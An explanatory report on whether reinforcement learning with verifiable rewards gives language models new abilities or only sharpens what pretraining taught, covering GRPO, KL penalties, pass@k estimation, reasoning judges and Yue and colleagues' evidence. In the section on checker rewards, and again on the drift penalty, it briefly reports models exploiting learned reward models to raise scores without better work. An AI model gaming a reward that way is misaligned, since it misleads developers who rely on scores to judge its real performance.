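# Whether reinforcement learning can take language models beyond their pretraining

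## How language models are pretrained and then trained by reward

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of mostly human writing. In post-training, developers train the model to answer questions and carry out tasks, and since late 2024 a growing share of this stage has been reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training software makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

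Researchers disagree about whether this reward training can give a model new abilities or only makes it use what it learned in pretraining more reliably.

Most of what outsiders know about how this training works comes from developers who release their models openly, especially the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI and other makers of closed models have published much less.

### Pretraining and the prior over answers

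A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it produces a probability for every token that might come next. During pretraining the software looks up the token that really does come next and computes a loss from the probability the model gave it:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the total loss. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, drawn from the web, books, code and documents.

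The loss measures only how well the model predicts text, so a newly pretrained model continues a prompt instead of answering it as a chatbot would. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, continues the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Researchers call a model at this stage a base model. Studies of reward training also use the term for whatever model the reward training starts from.

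The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so any particular long solution is improbable. If each token in a 500-token solution has probability 0.99, the model will produce that exact solution less than 1 percent of the time. But many differently worded solutions reach the same numerical answer, and their probabilities add up. If 3 in 100 solutions sampled from the model reach the right answer, the model assigns that answer a probability of about 3 percent before any further training. This distribution over answers is the model's prior. Reward training works on samples from the prior, at least at the start, so the dispute is often about what the prior contains.

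*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes reward training on DeepSeek-V3-Base, an important base model whose pretraining data the company has partly disclosed. The model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from ordinary web pages and e-books. DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text, but it found that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also included much mathematics and code, with many written-out chains of reasoning. DeepSeek uses this exposure to explain its results, saying that it lets the base model generate plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning can then pick out the good ones.

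### Training on chosen examples

The simplest way to change a base model is to train it on more text of the desired kind. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but summed only over the answer's tokens. A few thousand examples can be enough to set a style, but datasets have grown. Lambert counts about 10,000 instruction examples for OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, and about a million for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024.

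In distillation, developers sample long worked solutions from a stronger model that has already gone through heavy reward training, then fine-tune a smaller model to reproduce them. DeepSeek did this with its R1 model to train small Llama and Qwen models, which received no reinforcement learning for reasoning of their own. A model trained, by distillation or another method, to write out long reasoning before it answers is called a thinking model. Many experiments on reward training start from a thinking model, so their "base model" may already have been trained on the outputs of a model that someone else trained with reinforcement learning.

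### Rewards from a checker

Reinforcement learning trains a language model using scores for its answers, so it doesn't need example answers to copy. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer. This reward model then scores the language model's answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answers.

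Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* illustrates the checker with the sum of all primes below 20. The model works through the addition and puts its result in a box, and a short script extracts the boxed number and compares it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs the submitted function on test cases and commonly gives 1 only if every test passes. Lambert was on the team that coined the name RLVR, and he recalls that they first planned to use "ground truth" instead of "verifiable rewards". They changed it because a programming task can have many correct solutions rather than a single true answer.

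A score of this kind is an outcome reward, which depends on the final answer and not on the quality of the reasoning. A process reward instead scores the separate steps, which usually requires another trained model. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training, raising their scores without improving their work. An exact checker, however, works for a narrower set of problems. DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics questions ranged from regional contests to international olympiads, but the company left out proof problems because it had no reliable way to mark them automatically.

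### One step of GRPO

Much open work on reward training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It simplifies an older algorithm, PPO, which needs a second network about as large as the model to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO drops the second network and instead compares several answers to the same question. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, SemiAnalysis, a firm of industry analysts, expects closed laboratories to keep their own variants of PPO.

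Suppose the software takes one mathematics problem and samples eight rollouts, a rollout being one complete answer from the model. Two end in the right number and six do not. The checker gives the two a reward of 1 and the six a reward of 0, so the group mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.75 for each correct rollout and −0.25 for each wrong one. The standard deviation of the eight rewards is the square root of 0.1875, or 0.433, and dividing by it gives the number that drives the update, the advantage:

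advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The software changes the parameters to make the tokens of the two correct rollouts more probable in their places and the tokens of the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so a harmless mistake in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. The useful step is reinforced more than the mistake only over many rollouts, because it appears more often in the correct ones.

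The size of the push depends on how the group as a whole did.

| Correct out of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success therefore changes the model far more than a routine one, and a group in which all eight rollouts fail, or all succeed, has no differences in reward to learn from. Dividing by the standard deviation is a design choice, and *DRA-GRPO* (2025) describes a variant by Liu and colleagues that omits it. In the worked example, the advantages would then stay at +0.75 and −0.25, and groups in which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail would lose some of their extra weight.

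GRPO also inherits PPO's limit on how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. The software divides the probability of the sampled text under the updated model by its probability when it was generated. Once this ratio passes a set bound in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective. *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* uses bounds of 0.8 and 1.2 in its explanation of the method. DeepSeek used much looser bounds for R1 because it found that tight ones removed the learning signal from many tokens.

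*DeepSeekMath* describes supervised fine-tuning and GRPO with one formula, in which both methods adjust the log-probability of tokens in some body of text. Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of examples and gives every token a weight of 1. GRPO uses text generated by the current model and weights each token by its advantage, which can be negative. GRPO can therefore make the model's own mistakes less likely, and the text it trains on changes as the model does.

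### The penalty for drift

Developers usually subtract something from the reward when the model moves away from where it started. They keep a frozen copy, the reference model, and measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: sample answers from the model in training, take the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become than it was under the reference, and average. The quantity to maximise is then

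average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times more probable contributes about 2.3 to the average before the multiplication by β.

The penalty was first used with learned reward models, where it kept the language model from drifting toward text that fooled the reward model. It also helps preserve fluency and general skills that the reward does not measure. The penalty seems relevant to the dispute too, since a model tied closely to its starting point cannot go far beyond it. How closely it is tied varies a great deal between runs. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its base model by reinforcement learning alone, with β set to 0.001. It also replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over a run of 10,400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed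 the model's movement away from the base model but set no maximum distance. DeepSeek says it chose this arrangement partly to give the model room to explore.

### From o1 and R1 to 2026

Researchers were training models on correctness before the method became famous. Lambert traces it through STaR and TRICE, two methods from 2022 and 2023 that used known answers to improve a model's written reasoning, to Tülu 3 in 2024. The newer work differs in scale. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a closed model that produced long reasoning before answering. OpenAI's charts showed that accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used, both for reinforcement learning and for thinking about each question.

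DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with a published method and downloadable weights. Its forerunner, R1-Zero, is more relevant to the question of this report. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might restrict what the model would try. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts over the run. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and adherence to a required layout. Accuracy rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The model's answers grew longer during training, and it rechecked its work more often.

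R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To address this in R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand cleaned-up solutions and ran reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the model again on a wider set of filtered examples and ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, only slightly above R1-Zero, but followed instructions far better. Other developers quickly adopted the approach, and Lambert's table of notable reasoning-model reports for 2025 has 26 entries.

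It is harder to establish how much of a frontier model's training is now reinforcement learning. The most reliable information is about open models. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1, a fully open model with 32 billion parameters, took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, and that performance was still rising when the team had to stop. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured the energy use of post-training and found that, for thinking models, reinforcement learning used more energy than any other stage. Most of the GPU time went to generating rollouts, the answers a model produces during training. Their length helps explain this. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* estimates that a single training answer in mathematics or code has 10,000 to 100,000 tokens.

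Companies with closed models have released scattered figures that can't be checked, mostly in launch announcements. xAI said that it ran reinforcement learning for Grok 4, its 2025 model, "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the company put this at ten times the reinforcement learning compute of Grok 3. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training the model took more compute than pretraining its base model. For the later Composer 2.5, which starts from the open model Kimi K2.5, Cursor gives a share of 85 percent of compute, but that figure includes other additional training as well as reinforcement learning.

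These cases are probably not representative of the whole frontier, because a company that builds on another company's base model will naturally spend most of its own effort on the training that follows pretraining. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so outsiders have to estimate the split for the largest closed models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. Even if that is right, it does not settle whether reinforcement learning takes models beyond their pretraining, because a model that only became more reliable at things it could already do would also have scored higher.

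## What it means to go beyond the base model

Researchers who argue over whether reward training takes a model beyond its pretraining often mean different things by "beyond". The word covers at least five claims. Each needs its own test, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others. The models tested below are all open and have at most 32 billion parameters. Outsiders usually can't compare a closed model with its base model, because the company doesn't release the base model.

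### Five claims

The most modest claim is that the trained model is more accurate than the base model on a single try. Researchers test this by sampling answers from both models, with the same settings, on problems not used in the reinforcement learning, and comparing the average share of correct answers. Almost nobody disputes this claim, and R1-Zero's large gain on AIME 2024 is one example of such an improvement.

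A stronger claim is that reward training adds problems to a model's coverage, the set of problems it solves at least once in a given number of attempts. Suppose the base model and the trained model each get 1,024 attempts at every problem. If the trained model solves some problems that the base model fails every time, training has produced expansion at that number of attempts. If the trained model only solves more often the problems that the base model solved occasionally, training has produced sharpening. Most of the published argument is about this claim.

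Reward training might also teach a model to combine skills that it can already use separately. To test this, an experimenter can pick skills that the base model performs reliably on their own, reward the model on some combinations, and test it on others that appear in neither the pretraining text nor the reward training. The claim holds if the trained model succeeds on these new combinations and the base model fails even with many attempts. The experimenter has to know what the pretraining text contained, which is easiest with small models and invented tasks.

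A fourth claim is that the trained model uses methods absent from its training data. To test this, researchers must identify the method in a solution and search the pretraining data and any distilled examples for an equivalent, rather than compare the solution with the base model's answers. Even when the corpus is fully open, failing to find the method is weak evidence that it is absent, since the text may describe it in other words or another notation. A cleaner test would be to remove the method from the pretraining text, pretrain a model on what remains, and see whether the model uses the method after reward training.

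The last claim is that the model produces results no human had. Experts or a proof checker must confirm the result, and a search of the literature must find no earlier version. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reward training mostly sharpens the base model. In a talk on the paper, Yue and colleagues used the 37th move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as their standard for a real discovery, and they describe the move as the program's own strategy. But a result that is new to humans isn't necessarily beyond the base model, which could in principle find a new theorem if sampled enough times, with no reward training. Reward training could also take a weak model beyond its base without producing anything new to humans, for example by teaching it school algebra that it couldn't do before. To credit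 reward training with a new result, someone would have to give the base model the same problem and a comparable number of attempts.

### Pass@k and how to estimate it

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The figure for a benchmark is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

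Under this formula, even a low success rate can produce a high pass@k when k is large. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92 percent. If reward training then raises its success rate to 60 percent, accuracy on one try increases sixtyfold, but pass@256 rises only from 92 percent to nearly 100 percent.

Two models with the same accuracy can also differ widely in coverage. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that solves every problem half the time and another that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent, but with ten attempts the first reaches 99.9 percent while the second stays at 50. If reward training makes a model more like the second, its pass@1 can rise while its pass@k at large k falls below the base model's.

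Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a larger pool of samples. The usual method comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Draw n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is then

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers, taken from the pool of n, that contain no correct answer. It is zero if fewer than k answers are wrong. With 3 correct answers out of 256, the estimate of pass@64 is 58 percent.

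Putting the observed rate, 3/256, into the first formula is simpler and gives 53 percent, but this shortcut is too low on average. The curve of pass@k flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The bias can be calculated exactly for a fair coin, which has a 75 percent chance of landing heads at least once in two tosses. If someone tosses it twice and puts the observed share of heads into the formula, the result will be 0, 75 or 100 percent. These results average 62.5 percent, while the pool estimate averages the correct 75 percent.

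*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests for expansion by subtracting the base model's pass@256 from the trained model's. A positive difference means wider coverage overall. Because an average can hide gains that losses cancel, *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares the models problem by problem. On one 50-question test, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 12 questions before reward training and 12 after, but only 10 were the same. Some of that turnover may be luck, because a model can solve a very hard question on one run and miss it on the next.

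### Why any boundary depends on a sampling budget

A language model gives every finite string a probability above zero, including a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved. This is because the last step of its computation, the softmax, uses an exponential to turn each token's score into a probability, and the exponential of a finite number is never zero. Reward training therefore can't produce an answer outside the base model's support, the set of answers to which the base model gives a probability above zero. The support is too broad to be a useful definition of the base model's limit, since a program that picked tokens at random would have the same support. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a program would write any given 500-token solution with a probability of 1 in 10^2500.

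Sampling software often gives some strings a probability of exactly zero. With top-p set to 0.95, as Yue and colleagues had it, the software picks only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95 percent of the probability. Strings that need a token outside that set can't occur. Changing the setting can make them possible again, so these zeros are a poor guide to what the model has learned.

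Wu and colleagues instead call a question accessible if the model's chance of answering it correctly is above a stated threshold. Researchers need more attempts to check a lower threshold. If 8,192 attempts at a question all fail, they can be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below 0.037 percent, or about 1 in 2,700. If they make only 256 attempts and all fail, they can be equally confident only that the rate is below 1.2 percent. A claim that a base model can't solve a problem is incomplete without such a number.

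Whether a trained model appears to go beyond its base model can depend on how many attempts the base model is given. Wu and colleagues tested a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, before and after long reinforcement learning, on automatically generated problems about dice. The trained model solved 18 percent of them on one try and all of them within 32 tries. The starting model solved none on one try and 54 percent within 2,048. It solved the other 46 percent by 8,192 tries, so an experimenter who stopped at 2,048 would have mistakenly credited training with making those problems solvable.

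The mathematics of reward training leads to the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues work out the ideal outcome for a single question when training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model. The probability of every correct answer rises by the same factor and that of every wrong answer falls by another, so the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With the value of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, that is e^25, or about 72 billion. A correct answer with a base probability of one in a billion would end up at almost 99 percent. The literal definition counts this as no gain, because the answer was already in the base model's support, but the trained model can now solve a problem that the base model would never be seen to solve in any practical number of samples.

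Actual training falls far short of this ideal because it can only reinforce correct answers that appear in the rollouts. But the formula shows that a model can solve new problems even if training only reweights outputs the base model could already produce.

### Guessing on AIME, and grading the reasoning

Much of the evidence on coverage comes from AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guesses at random has a pass@1 of 0.1 percent. Their pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 guesses is right, is 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64 percent. On a 30-problem contest, they would be credited with about 19 problems. A language model can do better without solving anything if it can tell from the question that the answer is probably even or below 100. So when a base model catches up with a trained one at large k, the reason may be luck.

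The problem is worse when there are fewer possible answers. Dragoi and colleagues used a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached a pass@k of 100 percent at 8,192 attempts. A random guesser who knew the 30 values would have reached 100 percent in about 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues took several steps to guard against lucky guesses. They included programming tasks, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by accident. For AIME 2024, they asked a base model to answer without any reasoning and dropped the 12 of 30 problems it occasionally got right. The base model solved seven of the remaining 18 less than 5 percent of the time, and they read its reasoning for those rare successes. One case was ambiguous, but for five of the other six they found at least one sound solution by the model.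 Guessing therefore doesn't explain all of the base model's rare successes, though six problems are a very small sample.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tried to exclude guesses systematically. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought, the written reasoning before it, are right. The formula is the same as for pass@k, with c replaced by the number of attempts that meet both conditions. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter language model judge each one several times. They checked some of its verdicts themselves and reported results under three rules, requiring one approval, a majority, or unanimous approval.

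One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reward training. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as k grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every value of K up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, whose problems came out after the base model's training data ended. On MATH-500 and AMC23, however, the base model soon found sound solutions too, and on Minerva, which has many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement.

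Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer should improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time, flawed reasoning does so 10 percent of the time, and one rollout in five contains sound reasoning. The average reward is then 0.26. Under GRPO, the sound rollouts have an average advantage of about +1.46 and the flawed ones about −0.36, so training makes sound reasoning more common. The argument assumes large groups of rollouts and a model whose sound reasoning succeeds more often than its flawed reasoning. It also assumes that the model already produces some sound reasoning, so it describes the sharpening of an existing ability as much as the gain of a new one. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves, nearly all answers to the easier training questions were right after 180 steps, but the judge still found flaws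 in the reasoning behind a substantial share of them.

The weakest part of CoT-Pass@K is the judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) took 720 correct solutions by two small thinking models and damaged them in controlled ways. They then gave the original and damaged versions to three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues had used. The table gives the percentage of solutions each judge accepted.

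| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Wen and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number in the reasoning changed, answer still right | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer carried through the reasoning | 25 | 54 | 62 |

CoT-Pass@K sends the judge only solutions with correct answers, so the first two rows matter most. In those rows, the judges failed to detect the damage. Cutting off the last quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges accepted fewer solutions when the final answer was wrong, but the drop was smaller when the reasoning agreed with that answer. They seem to have mostly checked whether the reasoning matched the answer.

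This doesn't refute the result on Qwen2.5-32B. The edits were small, and a lenient reader might pass over one altered number as a slip. Taşaltı and colleagues also found that judges reject much of the work by older models. One judge approved 62 percent of the right answers from the Qwen2.5 generation and 95 percent of those from newer small models. At 64 attempts, the difference between pass@k and CoT-Pass@K was 19.7 points for the older generation and 4.1 for the newer. Wen and colleagues' judge may therefore have caught badly broken reasoning in the base model's answers, though the audit doesn't rule out that it also favored the tidier style of a trained model. For current models, CoT-Pass@K adds little to ordinary pass@k. Even a perfect judge wouldn't resolve the question of the sampling budget, because a lead at 1,024 attempts could still disappear at 10,000.

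Dragoi and colleagues avoid the need for a judge by measuring how reliably a model solves each problem. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, and that the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero as k grows. For pass@256, 92 percent of the weight falls on thresholds below 1 percent, where luck matters most. On a harder version of the probability problems, the starting model beat the reward-trained ones at large k, but its coverage dropped sharply at a threshold of just 2.5 percent.

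A threshold removes lucky hits, but it can also count sharpening as expansion. At a τ of 20 percent, a problem whose success rate rises from 1 percent to 30 percent counts as newly covered, and most participants in the debate would call that sharpening. A better measure of expansion is probably pass@k on tasks whose answers are hard to guess, such as programming problems with thorough tests.

### Twenty steps

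The second hard case, which doesn't involve guessing, is a task of 20 steps that must all go right. Suppose a base model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. Reward training then raises the success rate on each step to 0.9. This only sharpens what the base model could already do at each step, but it raises the chance of completing the task to 0.9^20, or about 12 percent.

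| Success rate per step | Whole task, one try | Whole task, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 0.6 | 0.004% | 0.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 12% | almost 100% |

The base model would need about 727,000 attempts to have an even chance of solving the task once, while the trained model would need six. For any number of attempts researchers have used in this debate, the trained model solves a task that the base model does not. This counts as expansion under the coverage definition, and it comes entirely from sharpening the steps.

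Whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond its pretraining depends on whether one counts steps or tasks, and researchers should state which they are counting. They can also measure both by giving the base model a correct partial solution, sampling only the next step, and repeating this along the whole chain. If the base model has a measurable success rate on every step, the trained model's new ability on the task comes from using old abilities more reliably. If the base model almost never finds one of the steps even with a correct start, and the trained model finds it regularly, reinforcement learning has added something at that step.

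The steps in a real solution aren't independent. A misreading at the start can spoil everything after it, and a model that checks its work can recover from an error that this calculation counts as fatal. The exact figures would change, but a modest gain per step would still become a large gain over a long task. The example also doesn't show how training could raise the step rates. On the full task, almost every group of rollouts would contain only failures, which give training nothing to learn from. The model would solve a five-step task of the same kind about 3 percent of the time, often enough for reward training to begin there, and the improvement could then carry over to longer tasks.

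## Evidence that reward training mostly sharpens the base model

The main evidence for the claim that reward training mostly sharpens a model is a paper that Yue and colleagues posted in April 2025, which was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave base models and their reward-trained versions hundreds of attempts at each problem, and the base models usually solved more problems. Later work has examined where the reward-trained models' gain on a single attempt comes from and why they solve fewer problems over many attempts. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

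### Base models catch up as attempts increase

Yue and colleagues mostly tested models that other groups had trained and released.

| Task | Starting models | Source of the reward training | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC23 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
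| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

The mathematics comparisons best isolate the effect of reward training, because that training started directly from pretrained models. Most of the reward-trained mathematics models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, which used the practice problems of two standard datasets and rewarded only correct answers. The programming models had been through other post-training before reward training, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, was a thinking model.

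Yue and colleagues gave both models in a pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and in most tests let them write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on AIME 2024 and AMC23, and usually 128 on the larger sets.

The trained models were more accurate on one attempt, but the base models improved faster with more attempts and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the stronger Oat-Zero and DAPO models began with leads of up to nearly 30 points, and their base models still overtook them. The DAPO result reversed when Wen and colleagues required sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. But base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where guessing is not a concern.

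Yue and colleagues list which problems each model solved on AIME 2024 and on a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems. These lists are useful because an average can rise or fall for many reasons.

| Test | Solved by both | Only by the starting model | Only by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19 | 4 | 1 |

The losses are too few to establish much. If losses and gains were equally likely, four losses and no gains would happen one time in 16. The near absence of gains matters more, because expansion would have to appear in the last column. Success rates on Minerva are consistent with this. After training, many more problems had success rates near 100 percent and fewer had rates of 10 or 20 percent, but more also had a rate of zero.

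Sometimes an apparent gain disappears when the base model gets more attempts. The AceReason-Nemotron paper reported that reward training had enabled its model to solve four AIME 2024 problems that the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had failed in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues sampled the starting model further, it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. They published a sound solution to each.

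### Whether the base model finds the solutions surprising

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model was writing solutions that its base model would consider unlikely. They used perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | problem, earlier tokens))

where T is the number of tokens in the solution. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave the tokens a typical probability of one half.

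Yue and colleagues picked two AIME 2024 problems at random. For each problem, they sampled 16 solutions from the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 16 from its trained version, then computed each solution's perplexity under the base model. The trained model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions, so they resembled text that the base model readily produces. They conclude from this that the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning paths.

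This is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion, because it covers only two problems and averaging over tokens hides rare steps. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model would choose once in a million tries. That token raises the solution's perplexity by only about 1.4 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from the effect of ordinary differences in wording. The test shows that the trained model still writes much like its base model, but not that the base model would find the decisive step.

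### Six algorithms and more training

A better algorithm might expand coverage. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms, using 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems. They tested the trained models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
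|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |

All six algorithms more than doubled accuracy on one attempt and barely changed coverage. Yue and colleagues measure the remaining room for improvement by subtracting the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. On the held-out Omni-MATH problems, this gap is between 41 and 45 points for every algorithm, which they take as a sign that current methods are far from making full use of the base model. The gap somewhat overstates the room for improvement, since pass@256 includes some lucky answers.

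All six trained models finished slightly above the base model on MATH-500, so these figures don't show a general loss of coverage. But as GRPO training continued from step 150 to step 450, coverage of the held-out Omni-MATH problems (pass@256) fell from 68.3 to 63.9 percent, while accuracy rose from 25.1 to 28.3 percent.

The narrow training data may explain part of that fall. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through the 2,000-problem set about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones, so much of the later training improved performance on problems the model had already practised. The run was also short compared with R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. Some later runs lasted much longer and their developers report wider coverage, so these results can't be assumed to hold for longer training.

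Yue and colleagues also tried sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8. This improved coverage slightly, but the base model's was still higher at large k. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 left accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much worse. They also raised the trained model's temperature, which makes sampling more varied, until its output was as varied as the base model's. This recovered only some of the lost coverage, so reduced variety in word choice explains only part of the loss.

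### Distillation raises the whole curve

Distillation gave a different result from reward training. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5-Math-7B to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This model stayed well above the base model as k grew, while Oat-Zero, made from the same base model by reward training, did not. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher and expand what a model can solve.

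The comparison shows that pass@k can detect wider coverage when it occurs, and that a 7B model can gain it. But it doesn't establish that reward training in general cannot expand coverage. The teacher, R1, was itself a product of reward training on a much larger base model. The patterns it passed on could have come from the larger model's pretraining, the reward training, or both. Comparing DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero would help separate the two, and Yue and colleagues write on their project page that they are working on this.

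### From the results to the conclusion

If reward training gives a model new reasoning abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails to solve in a large but practical number of attempts. This test is fair only if the benchmark has enough problems beyond the base model's reach. Qwen2.5-7B solves 96.2 percent of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, which leaves 19 problems on which new abilities could appear. The held-out Omni-MATH problems are a better test because about 250 of them remain unsolved.

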